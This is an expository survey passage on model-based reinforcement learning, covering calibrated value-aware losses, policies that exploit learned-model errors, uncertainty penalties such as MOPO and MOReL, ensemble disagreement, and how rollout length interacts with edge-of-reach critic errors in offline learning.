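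EfficientZero's consistency loss should help with this second problem, because it pulls the latent states after left and right towards the encoding of the same observation. It doesn't solve the first. Jiang explains that a loss on latent predictions also has its own flaw in a random environment, because the encoder can reduce the loss by discarding whatever is hard to predict, even if the agent needs that information.

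Both examples are worst cases built on fixed data. MuZero keeps collecting new data, so if its model predicted 100 for always going right, the agent would soon try it, receive less, and correct the model. An agent that learns only from fixed data could not make this correction. The loss may also be sound in environments with more structure. Jiang cites evidence for this in linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, and *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) develops the theory of MuZero-style learning for the same problems.

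### Correcting the loss

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, identify the general fault behind Jiang's first example. They call a loss uncalibrated if minimising it can give a wrong answer even when the right one is available. When a random model makes one prediction and the loss compares it with one real outcome, the expected squared error has three parts:

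$$\underbrace{\big(\text{error in the average}\big)^2}_{\text{what training should reduce}}+\underbrace{\text{variance of the model's prediction}}_{\text{an unwanted penalty}}+\underbrace{\text{variance of the real outcome}}_{\text{the same for every model}}$$

In Jiang's game, the true model's loss is $0+\tfrac14+\tfrac14$, which is higher than the wrong model's $0+0+\tfrac14$ because the loss penalises the true model for reproducing the game's randomness.

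The middle term is easy to remove, because a program can draw any number of samples from its own model. Voelcker and colleagues draw at least two predictions from the same starting point, estimate the variance from their spread and subtract it. With this correction, the wrong model no longer has a lower loss than the true one. Both of Jiang's models have a loss of 1/4, because they predict the same average reward for each action. Telling them apart would require information about the states or about the values of other policies.

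MuZero's loss has another fault when the model is stochastic, because it also trains the value function. Suppose a perfect model predicts state A or state C with equal probability, and that A is worth 0 and C is worth 10. When the model predicts A in a game that actually went to C, the loss moves the value of A towards 10. Over many games, the average target for both states is 5, even though the model is perfect. Subtracting the variance doesn't solve this, because it corrects only the average value, not the value of each state. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss to train only the model, and training the value function separately with ordinary bootstrapping from the state in question.

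Neither fault affects a deterministic model, which has no variance of its own. MuZero and most of its successors use deterministic models, and Voelcker and colleagues prove that these can be enough to predict accurate values even in a random environment. If a step leads to states worth 4 and 8 with equal probability, the model only needs to predict one latent state worth the average, 6. Such a state exists if the state space is connected and the value function is continuous, because the function then takes every value between 4 and 8. The proof covers one step and one value function, and it doesn't show that training will find the right model.

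Voelcker and colleagues first tested the corrections on 1,000 small random problems with models too simple to represent the environment fully. The corrected loss gave the most accurate values except in nearly deterministic environments. MuZero's original loss did badly even in those environments, because the models started out highly random.

They then trained agents on seven difficult simulated tasks with humanoid and dog robots. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved the humanoid results but made less difference for the dog. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. This may be because the randomness makes it harder for the critic to exploit errors in the model. On the humanoid tasks, the best agent overall had a deterministic model and a separately trained value function. All of these agents were trained with a consistency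 loss like EfficientZero's. When it was removed, they made almost no progress on the humanoid tasks.

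## The case for penalising unfamiliar predictions: policies that exploit model errors

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot try the actions its model overrates in the real environment, so it never gets the results that would correct the model. Its policy can keep moving towards whatever the model overrates most, even if the model's average error on the training data is low. The proposed remedy is to reduce the reward wherever the model has too little data to support its predictions.

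### Why the best-looking action is usually overrated

Suppose that ten actions are each worth exactly 10. The model's estimate for each one contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so on average the model overrates none of them. But the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, and the highest of ten such estimates averages 11.54, which is 1.54 more than the action is worth. With 100 actions the average excess is 2.51, and with 1,000 it is 3.24. A policy that makes hundreds of choices in a row has far more than 1,000 possible sequences of actions, although their errors are partly shared, which reduces the effect.

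So far the errors have not reduced the agent's reward, because all ten actions are equally good. But if we add a familiar action worth 11, whose value the model predicts correctly, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one of the other ten appears to be worth more. The agent then chooses one of those ten and earns one point less than the familiar action would have given it.

Errors on unfamiliar actions would be hard to detect from the training data. If 99 per cent of the recorded steps used the familiar action, the model's root-mean-square error on the data would be only 0.1. Yet the policy would switch to an unfamiliar action only if the model overestimated that action by more than 1.

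Halving the errors on the unfamiliar actions would lower the chance of a wrong choice from 82 to 21 per cent. Subtracting 2 points from every unfamiliar estimate would lower it to 1.3 per cent without improving the model. This makes a penalty attractive, but applying one requires knowing which estimates are unreliable and roughly by how much.

### The agent that stopped the fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports the best-known case of model exploitation. The agent played a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of more than 750 counts as solving the task.

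The training data was 10,000 recorded games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second, recurrent network learned to predict a probability distribution for the next compressed frame, and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller entirely inside this model.

In the first experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in some imagined games. When a fireball began to form, the agent could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither is possible in the real game. The controller also received the recurrent network's hidden state as an input. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that this gave it access to the game engine's memory, not only to what a player sees.

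Their remedy was to make the model more random by raising its temperature. A low temperature concentrates the predictions on the likeliest outcomes, and a high one spreads them out. They trained an agent at each setting and tested it in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
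| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, agents that almost always survived in the model did slightly worse than random play in the real game. The model itself caused part of this failure. At a temperature of 0.10, its monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn from. At 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the agent did better in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the imagined game became too hard and the real score fell.

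Extra randomness makes it harder for a policy to rely on a precise trick, but it affects accurate and inaccurate predictions alike. The right amount also has to be found by trial and error, which here meant playing the real game. An uncertainty penalty is more selective because it is meant to apply only where the model is unreliable.

### False successes in robot training

Robot policies can also earn imagined reward for attempts that would fail in reality, because video models often show the robot succeeding when it narrowly missed, as Liu and colleagues found. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in its training curves. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, the policy's success rate kept rising inside the video model but lagged behind in the benchmark itself. The gap narrowed after the team refitted the model on recordings of the improved policy.

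They also tested whether more recordings of the starting policy would have been enough. Adding 1,000 to the original 1,500 raised average success on two sets of tasks only from 75.8 to 77.5 per cent. When the extra 1,000 came from the improved policy instead, success reached 82.5 per cent. So the model needed data on what the improved policy did, and greater accuracy on the starting policy's behaviour helped little.

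Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, kept the same video model fixed and discounted its doubtful successes. They trained a separate network to detect false predictions, which they call hallucinations. To build its training data, they had the video model regenerate recorded action sequences, eight frames at a time, and compared each clip with the real footage. Three measures scored similarity in image features, depth and motion, and a fourth scored image quality. They rescaled each measure to between 0 and 1 and subtracted the average of the four from 1 to get a hallucination score $H$.

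The detector learns to predict this score from the generated clip, the robot's actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout. It therefore needs no real future frames while the policy trains. The reward $R$ for each clip becomes

$$\tilde R=(1-\alpha H)\,R$$

With $\alpha=0.3$ and $H=0.5$, a predicted success earns a reward of 0.85 instead of 1. A predicted failure earns 0 with or without the rule, so the rule lowers the reward only for predicted successes.

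To check the detector, people labelled 50 clips, 18 of them as hallucinated. Given one clip of each kind, the detector scored the hallucinated one higher 94 per cent of the time. A score based on image quality alone did so 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture does not indicate a correct prediction.

The success rates on three sets of LIBERO tasks, with $\alpha=0.3$, were:

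| Tasks | Imitation only | Trained in the model, no penalty | Trained in the model, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Average | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

The penalty helped a lot on one set of tasks, helped a little on another, and hurt slightly on the Goal tasks. With $\alpha=1$, success on the Goal tasks rose to 66.2 per cent, so the best penalty strength depended on the task. On a real robot, the penalised policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials over two tasks, compared with 29 for the unpenalised policy and 27 for imitation alone. The three-trial difference between the penalised and unpenalised policies could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues also don't identify any specific model error that the unpenalised policy had learned to exploit, so their results are only indirect evidence that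 the penalty works by preventing exploitation.

### MOPO: subtract the uncertainty from the reward

Penalties matter most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset without further contact with the environment. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) derived a penalty from the exact form of the simulation lemma.

A policy $\pi$ has real return $\eta[\pi]$ and return $\hat\eta[\pi]$ in the model. We assume that the reward function is known, that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and that there is a function $u(s,a)$ that is never smaller than the total variation distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions.

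1. The lemma makes the difference between $\hat\eta[\pi]$ and $\eta[\pi]$ equal to a discounted sum over the imagined rollout. Each term is the cost of misplacing the next state at that step.
2. The values of two states can differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Misplacing a share $u$ of the probability therefore changes the return by at most $\gamma u/(1-\gamma)$.
3. Subtract this worst case from the reward at every step:

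$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

4. The return computed with the penalised reward, $\tilde\eta[\pi]$, can then never exceed the real return $\eta[\pi]$, whatever the policy.

Now let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalised return, and let $U(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of $u$ that a policy $\pi$ can expect along its imagined rollout. For any other policy $\pi$,

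$$\eta[\hat\pi]\;\ge\;\tilde\eta[\hat\pi]\;\ge\;\tilde\eta[\pi]\;=\;\hat\eta[\pi]-\lambda U(\pi)\;\ge\;\eta[\pi]-2\lambda U(\pi)$$

The first inequality is step 4. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised return. The third follows from the lemma again, since the model's estimate of the return of $\pi$ is too low by at most $\lambda U(\pi)$.

The result includes the uncertainty of the comparison policy $\pi$ but not of $\hat\pi$. The penalty keeps the model's estimate for the chosen policy from being too high, but it also lowers the estimate for the best policy.

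If $\pi$ is the policy that collected the data, $U(\pi)$ should be small, because the model was trained on states that policy visited. The trained policy should then do at least about as well as the data-collecting policy. If $\pi$ is the best policy, the result guarantees near-optimal behaviour only if the model is accurate along that policy's path.

In the corridor, the rotten step leads to an outcome worth either 10 or 0, and the model assigns 0.367 of the probability to the wrong outcome. It can therefore overestimate the step's value by at most 3.67. Subtracting this from the model's estimate of 6.67 gives the true value, 3.0, and the agent correctly goes left.

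The theoretical penalty is severe. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda$ is 99, so misplacing one per cent of the probability reduces the reward by 0.99, almost the most the agent could earn in a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$.

They also had no way to compute a valid $u$. Their program is MBPO with a penalty based on the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state and reward. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. Later accounts, including the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe methods of this type as penalising disagreement between the networks, but the original penalises a predicted standard deviation, which mainly represents randomness in the environment. If a step is truly random, the penalty remains however often the data cover it.

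### MOReL: end the rollout in unfamiliar territory

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) introduced a stricter method at the same time. It divides all combinations of state and action into known and unknown. A combination is known if the total variation distance between prediction and truth is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. An unknown combination sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a large negative reward at every step. The idea of "known" states comes from Kearns and Singh, whose algorithm sought out unknown states to learn about them. MOReL's policy instead learns to avoid them.

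Suppose that rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$ and that HALT pays $-R$ per step. If the search for the best policy in this altered model is exact, and the model starts episodes in the right states, the trained policy's loss is at most

$$\eta[\pi^*]-\eta[\hat\pi]\;\le\;\frac{4\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha\;+\;\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps before the best policy $\pi^*$ first reaches an unknown combination in the real environment. With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, returns range from −100 to 100. If the best policy leaves familiar territory after 100 steps, the second term is 73. If it leaves after 500 steps, the term is only 1.3, and if it never leaves, the term is zero.

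The term with $\alpha$ shrinks as the dataset grows, but more recordings of the same behaviour may never remove the second term. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every offline algorithm must lose as much as this second term, up to a logarithmic factor. For a realistic dataset, though, the guarantee is, as usual, too loose to be informative. With $\alpha=0.01$, the $\alpha$ term alone is 396, about twice the largest possible loss.

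*MOReL* and *MOPO* differ mainly in how they treat brief unfamiliar stretches of a rollout. If a good route includes only one unfamiliar step, MOPO penalises that step but lets the policy collect the later rewards, whereas MOReL ends the rollout there. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the two algorithms as otherwise similar.

Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from the cloned policy serves a related purpose, but it measures how unusual an action is for the human players rather than how uncertain the model is.

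### What ensemble disagreement can miss

MOReL needs to decide which combinations are known without access to the truth. It trains four networks on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. If $f_i(s,a)$ is network $i$'s predicted next state, the disagreement is the largest distance between any two predictions:

$$\operatorname{disc}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\big\|f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\big\|$$

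Suppose the networks predict that a robot arm will move 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6 centimetres. The disagreement is 0.6 centimetres, so the combination counts as unknown if the designer has set the threshold at 0.5.

As in MBPO's ensemble, the networks tend to diverge where data are scarce. But suppose that each prediction is the truth plus a shared error $b$ and an individual error $e_i$. When the program subtracts one prediction from another, $b$ cancels:

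$$f_i-f_j=(\text{truth}+b+e_i)-(\text{truth}+b+e_j)=e_i-e_j$$

Measuring disagreement therefore doesn't detect errors that the networks share, however large. Such errors can easily arise when the networks have the same design and training data. If no recording shows the arm hitting an obstacle, all four networks may predict that the arm will pass straight through it.

The measure can also flag harmless predictions. The networks' predictions may differ in ways that don't affect reward, or the model may be accurate where the program can't confirm it. Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge that their method will label some accurate predictions as unknown.

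*Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the true model error can't be measured directly because it depends on the real transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't have. A designer can only try to bound the error, and then has to tune a threshold or a penalty weight. If the designer does this by running policies in the environment, the learning is no longer strictly offline.

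Large video models also require a lot of compute, and *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) describes training an ensemble of diffusion models as computationally daunting. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a single world model. When a vision-language model judges an imagined robot attempt successful, the system replays the same actions in the world model with fresh random noise, and discards the attempt if the second video shows a failure.

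This filter raised average success on four sets of LIBERO tasks from 49.4 to 52.3 per cent with a video model not trained on those tasks. With a model also trained on one demonstration of each task, the average rose from 54.5 to 57.1 per cent. The longest tasks had the largest gains, of 5 to 6 percentage points. The first video model was very inaccurate on tasks with unfamiliar objects, and training in it hardly improved the policy on those tasks, with or without the filter.

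Like an ensemble, the replay misses consistent errors. It has a 70 per cent chance of catching a false success that appears in three out of ten replays, but it cannot catch one that appears in every replay.

### Scores on the standard benchmark

Both 2020 papers used D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets. The relevant part has 12 datasets from three simulated robots, recorded with random, partly trained and expert policies or mixtures of these. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The average scores were:

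| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| MOReL | 64.4 |
| CQL (model-free) | 54.9 |
| BEAR (model-free) | 39.8 |
| MOPO | 36.6 |
| BRAC-v (model-free) | 31.4 |
| MBPO, without a penalty | 23.5 |
| SAC (model-free) | 4.1 |

The MBPO average is computed from the scores in *MOPO*, and the other averages come from *MOReL*. Comparing MOPO with MBPO is the most useful way to judge the penalty, because the two programs are otherwise nearly the same. MOPO scored higher on 11 of the 12 datasets. The gap between MOReL and MOPO is harder to interpret, because they also use different policy learners and MOReL assumes the reward function is known.

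Kidambi and colleagues also plotted the policies' real returns during training. Without a safeguard, returns on three of the four robots could drop sharply after a few hundred updates, as one would expect if the policy had begun to exploit the model. With MOReL, returns rose almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the real one.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) reports the best D4RL average among the methods it compares. It trains the policy against the worst transitions that the model's uncertainty allows, rather than subtracting a penalty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps MOReL's basic structure but ends rollouts when they enter unfamiliar territory, with no further reward or penalty.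 It is unclear which of the two methods is stronger. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses penalties to train real robots from recorded data, combining MOPO's approach with PPO, a widely used policy-learning algorithm.

### What a penalty forbids

The main objection is that a penalty treats an action as bad merely because there is little data on it. In the version of the corridor where the rotten step works 80 per cent of the time, going right is really worth 7.2, against 4.5 for going left. If the agent got across in all three of its tries, a standard 95 per cent bound (Hoeffding's inequality) would still allow the true chance of success to be 0.78 below the observed one. After a penalty of that size, going right appears to be worth 1.9, so the agent goes left and gets 2.7 less on average. If it kept succeeding about 80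 per cent of the time, it would need 21 tries before the penalised estimate for going right rose above 4.5.

Something similar may have happened on a D4RL dataset that mixes expert and weaker recordings of the one-legged hopper. Imitating the recordings scored 111.9 and MBPO scored 56.0, but MOPO scored only 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance even when the dataset contains it. This isn't true of every penalty, since MOReL scored 108.7 on the same data.

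A policy trained with a penalty can still go beyond the recorded behaviour. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learning to run and changed the rewards so that it had to jump as well. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new rewards. MOPO's policy scored 4,017, against 2,971 for MBPO and 1,070 for the best model-free offline method. On a second task, in which a four-legged robot had to run at an angle to its recorded direction, MOPO scored slightly higher than the best recording, while MBPO scored almost nothing.

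Those who need guarantees reply that the learner can't distinguish a good untested action from a bad one. In the corridor, an agent with only a 0.3 chance of crossing would still succeed three times in a row in about one in 37 sets of three attempts, and its data would look the same. In medicine or driving, where a bad choice may hurt someone, it can be reasonable to give up some reward to stay close to the existing policy's performance. This justifies caution, but the guarantee holds only if $u$ bounds the model's error, and neither predicted variance nor ensemble disagreement is certain to bound it.

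Others doubt that offline agents need the penalty, or that it works for the stated reason. An agent called NEUBAY does without it, and research on "edge-of-reach" states concludes that short rollouts caused failures that earlier work had attributed to model error.

The case for a penalty is much weaker when an agent can safely collect more data. An unfamiliar action may then be worth trying because the result will improve the model. Sutton's Dyna gave a bonus to actions that had not been tried for a long time, the opposite of MOPO's penalty.

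## Do short rollouts protect the policy or harm it?

A short rollout limits how far the model's errors build up, but most of the estimated return then comes from the critic. Whether this helps the policy depends on whether the model after many steps is less accurate than the critic's estimate for the last imagined state. Researchers first worried mostly about the model's errors. Work on offline learning since 2024 shows that the critic's errors can do more damage, and that much longer rollouts can help.

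### How fast errors grow when researchers measure them

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) measured how prediction error grows on artificial systems whose stability they could set. Each system had three state variables and changed linearly from step to step, with some noise and random actions. A number $\rho$ determined whether a disturbance eventually died away ($\rho$ below 1) or kept growing ($\rho$ above 1). They trained neural networks on 100 recorded trajectories to predict one step ahead, then fed each prediction back in to predict the next step.

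With $\rho$ well below 1, the error rose for a few steps and then levelled off. It became much larger as $\rho$ approached 1, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot. Of the factors varied, $\rho$ had the largest effect. More noise raised the error but didn't make it grow faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 had little effect on the growth, as long as the dynamics stayed equally strong. On three simulated robots, no type of model was consistently the most accurate.

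This agrees with the bound of Asadi and colleagues, in which errors explode only where the environment magnifies small differences. But Lambert and colleagues report that in most cases the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control. On the linear systems, a model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural networks.

Predicting in a latent space may slow the growth of error during a rollout. *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a latent model of a quadrotor drone with one that predicts the drone's physical state directly. It divides the error of each model's free-running rollout by the same model's error when given the true past states. After 60 steps, or three seconds of flight, this ratio was about 2.4 for the direct model and 1.4 for the latent one.

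The latent space explains only part of the latent model's accuracy. The model was also trained on 20-step rollouts, while Rao and colleagues describe the usual direct approach as training on single steps. Much of the accuracy came from known physics. To get the drone's position from the latent state, they used a decoder that computes the motion from the rotors' thrust and learns only a correction. In a separate comparison, the average position error was 8.80 metres for the direct model, 5.56 for the latent model with an ordinary decoder and 1.43 with the physics-based one.

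Neither study trained a policy on the rollouts. The drone's controller uses the model to search at most 20 steps ahead before each action. These measurements show how wrong a long rollout can get, but not whether a critic would have been more accurate.

### Is compounding the real fault?

Jiang argues that compounding error gets too much blame. With rewards of at most 1, the simulation lemma multiplies the transition error by the square of the effective horizon, but one of those two factors is just the largest possible return. As a share of that return, the error grows only linearly with the horizon, and almost no method that learns from single transitions can do better in general. For finding a good policy, the model-based error bound stays linear on this scale, while the bounds for popular model-free methods often grow with the square of the horizon.

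If the error accumulates so mildly, the trouble must lie in the one-step error itself. The lemma requires that error to be small in total variation distance. Maximum likelihood training can achieve this, given enough data and a model able to represent the true dynamics. It reduces the KL divergence, and Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For example, a divergence of 0.02 allows a distance of at most 0.1.

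Many deep learning models instead output a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the true one. As in the robot arm example, that distance can be tiny while the total variation distance is at its maximum. An image of Pong without the ball differs from the correct image in only a few pixels, yet the real game would never show it during a rally. Jiang points to a 2017 study by Erik Talvitie, in which pixel models easily produced such impossible images and their errors often accumulated badly. The objection applies less to MBPO, whose networks output a probability distribution.

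A squared-distance loss is still justified if similar states have similar values. If $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the policy's value in the model, then for a true next state $s'$ and a prediction $\hat s'$,

$$|\hat V(\hat s')-\hat V(s')|\le L\,\|\hat s'-s'\|$$

Substituting this into the simulation lemma bounds the gap between real and imagined return by $\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}$ times the average prediction error on the states the policy actually visits. With $\gamma=0.99$, $L=2$ and an average error of 0.01, the gap is at most 1.98. Linear control problems have smooth value functions of this kind, but walking tasks may not.

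Linear accumulation is compatible with the explosive growth that Lambert and colleagues measured, because $L$ depends on the dynamics and can be very large in an unstable system. If each step multiplies a displacement by $g$, and the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, $L$ can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma g)$. For $\gamma=0.99$, that is about 9 when $g=0.9$, 100 when $g=1$ and 10,000 when $g=1.01$.

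Shortening the rollouts doesn't remove this problem either. A critic that trains only on one-step predictions still learns values for the model rather than the environment. The false 6.0 in the corridor would have spread to the start cell through one-step updates just as it did through longer rollouts. Short rollouts do avoid predicting from states that the model itself generated.

### Values that nothing corrects

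Bootstrapping also accumulates errors. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes rollout length as a dilemma because long rollouts accumulate the model's errors, while short ones require many updates from value estimates whose biases accumulate over the task. With five-step rollouts, information about a reward 1,000 steps away has to pass through the critic's estimates about 200 times.

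In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave offline methods a perfect model by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself. They kept the rest of the training procedure. The policies got much worse on most of the datasets, though they should have improved if model error had been the only problem.

To see why, suppose an agent moves along a row of numbered cells, at most one cell per step. The dataset covers cells 0 to 10, and each rollout lasts five steps.

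1. Every rollout starts from a cell in the dataset. The furthest cell that the agent can reach is 15, and it can get there only on the fifth step, from cell 10.
2. Each imagined step updates the critic's value for the state it starts from, with the next state's value as part of the target.
3. Cell 15 can appear in these updates as a next state but never as a starting state. The critic therefore uses its value as a target and never corrects it.
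4. Suppose that cell 15 is worth nothing, but the untrained network happens to value it at 20. With $\gamma=0.99$ and no rewards on the way, the updates push the value of going right towards 19.8 in cell 14, and eventually towards 19.0 in cell 10.
5. The policy learns to head for cell 15. Because one network estimates all the values, raising the values of cells 10 to 14 tends to raise that of cell 15 as well, and the next round of updates starts from a higher number.

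Sims and colleagues call cell 15 an edge-of-reach state, meaning one that the agent can reach on the last step of a rollout but no earlier, whatever its policy. Neither more rollouts of the same length nor perfect predictions would help, because no rollout of that length would continue from that cell to show what happens next.

A test of this explanation used a flat plane on which each action moves the agent by a chosen amount. Rollouts started inside a central square and lasted 10 steps, while real episodes lasted 30. The model was exact. Performance rose for the first 25 rounds of training, and then the policy began to drift towards places where it had no data. After about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states, the estimated values grew without limit, and the final policy's behaviour was unrelated to the reward.

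Supplying the correct values for edge-of-reach states alone, only 0.4 per cent of the states, made the problem disappear. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, at least in an environment simple enough for the correct values to be known.

### A more cautious critic

Nobody can look up the correct values in a real task, so the practical remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), uses disagreement instead. It trains a group of critics, usually ten, and takes the lowest of their estimates as the target:

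$$Q^n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_i Q^i\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

Like the models in an ensemble, the critics tend to differ where they have little data. If four of them gave cell 15 values of 20, 8, 3 and −1, the target would use the lowest, −1. An extra training term keeps the critics from becoming too similar.

This kind of pessimism restricts the policy less than it would without a model. A model-free offline method has data only on the recorded actions, so pessimistic critics give low values to nearly all other actions. In RAVL, the current policy chooses the actions in the rollouts, so the critics also train on new actions and give low values mainly to states at the edge of what the rollouts reach.

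The main test used nine datasets from the D4RL benchmark, three for each of three simulated robots. MOBILE, one of the strongest methods at the time, penalises the reward where the model is uncertain. An exact model has no uncertainty, so with the simulator the penalty is always zero. These are the average scores for each robot, with 100 for an expert:

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, exact model |
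|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

The paper's statement that existing methods "completely fail" is accurate for the walker and two of the three hopper datasets, but the loss in performance on the half-cheetah was small. The result should also apply to MOPO and other methods that combine a penalty with very short rollouts, because they all reduce to the same procedure without the penalty. Sims and colleagues extend it to MOReL, but MOReL used rollouts of up to 500 steps, so it may have had far fewer states at the edge.

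Defenders of short rollouts can reply that nobody with an exact model would cut the rollouts short, so what matters is whether the same mechanism causes failures with a learned model. Sims and colleagues tested this by removing the penalty and keeping the learned model. The critic's values climbed past ten billion. Values that high would require imagined rewards of about 100 million per step, but the imagined rewards were below 10 and no higher than the real ones. The policy was therefore not exploiting falsely high rewards in the model. States invented by the model may still have contributed, since the critic wasn't trained on them either.

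The RAVL paper also claims that uncertainty penalties work mainly by discouraging visits to states at the edge of the rollouts' reach, but the evidence for this is weaker. On three datasets, MOPO's penalty had correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 with the disagreement among RAVL's critics, which is meant to detect those states. The two measures overlap, but much of what MOPO penalises is not at the edge.

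With learned models, RAVL averages 77.3 over 12 datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE, so cautious critics alone recover nearly all the benefit of a good penalty. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the models for these tasks are unusually accurate. On a harder benchmark with camera images, they kept a penalty for model uncertainty alongside the cautious critics because the penalty improved results.

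### When fresh data keep coming in

All of this applies to fixed datasets. An agent that keeps collecting data should be affected much less. If its critic overrates a state at the edge, the policy heads for that state, and the agent eventually reaches it in the real environment. The state then enters the replay buffer, new rollouts start from it, and the critic learns its value. The same process tends to correct optimistic errors in the corridor.

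Some risk remains because MBPO updates its critic many times for every real step, so the critic's value estimates could rise a lot before the correcting data arrive. Errors are harder to correct when a rollout ends in a state that can't exist. The agent can never visit that state, so new data can remove it from rollouts only indirectly, by improving the model. Earlier researchers had found that such states caused overestimated values even in agents that were still collecting data.

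Sims and colleagues did not test this setting, but they suggest that the effect might implicitly encourage exploration there, which would sometimes be useful.

### Rollouts of several hundred steps

The opposite remedy is to run the model for so long that the critic's last estimate hardly counts. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, split the target for a rollout of $H$ steps into two parts:

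$$\underbrace{\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1}}_{\text{imagined rewards}}+\underbrace{\gamma^H\,\hat Q_{t+H}}_{\text{critic's estimate of the rest}}$$

Suppose again that the critic overrates the last state by 20. With $\gamma=0.99$, this error adds 19 to the target after 5 steps, 10.5 after 64, 1.5 after 256 and 0.1 after 512. But the longer rollouts also add hundreds of imagined rewards to the target, and each of these may be wrong.

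The NEUBAY algorithm has no penalty for unfamiliar actions. It trains 100 models and treats each one as a possible version of the environment. Each rollout uses a single model throughout, whereas MBPO picks a network at every step. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to infer from what happens which version it is in. It is trained to maximise the average return over all the models, not the return in the worst one.

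Ni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two slot machines. The dataset covers only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, an agent never plays the second machine. An agent trained on the average case tries it briefly, then stays with whichever machine pays better. Over 100 plays, it loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. This answers the main objection to penalties, but only where a few bad tries are acceptable.

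To keep long rollouts usable, NEUBAY stops each one when its models' predictions disagree too much. By default, the threshold is the largest disagreement found anywhere in the training data. MACURA used a similar rule but capped rollouts at ten steps, whereas NEUBAY's can run to the end of the episode. NEUBAY also uses layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside each network to a standard size and so limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. In a test on the half-cheetah, predictions without it began to grow uncontrollably after about ten steps. Layer normalisation prevents this growth, but the predictions can still be wrong.

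The resulting rollouts were very long by the field's standards. On 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

Lowering the threshold made the rollouts shorter and the policies much worse:

| Rollout stops when disagreement exceeds | D4RL robots (12 datasets) | NeoRL robots (9 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| The largest value in the data | 80.1 | 64.7 |
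| The 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| The 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| The 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 |

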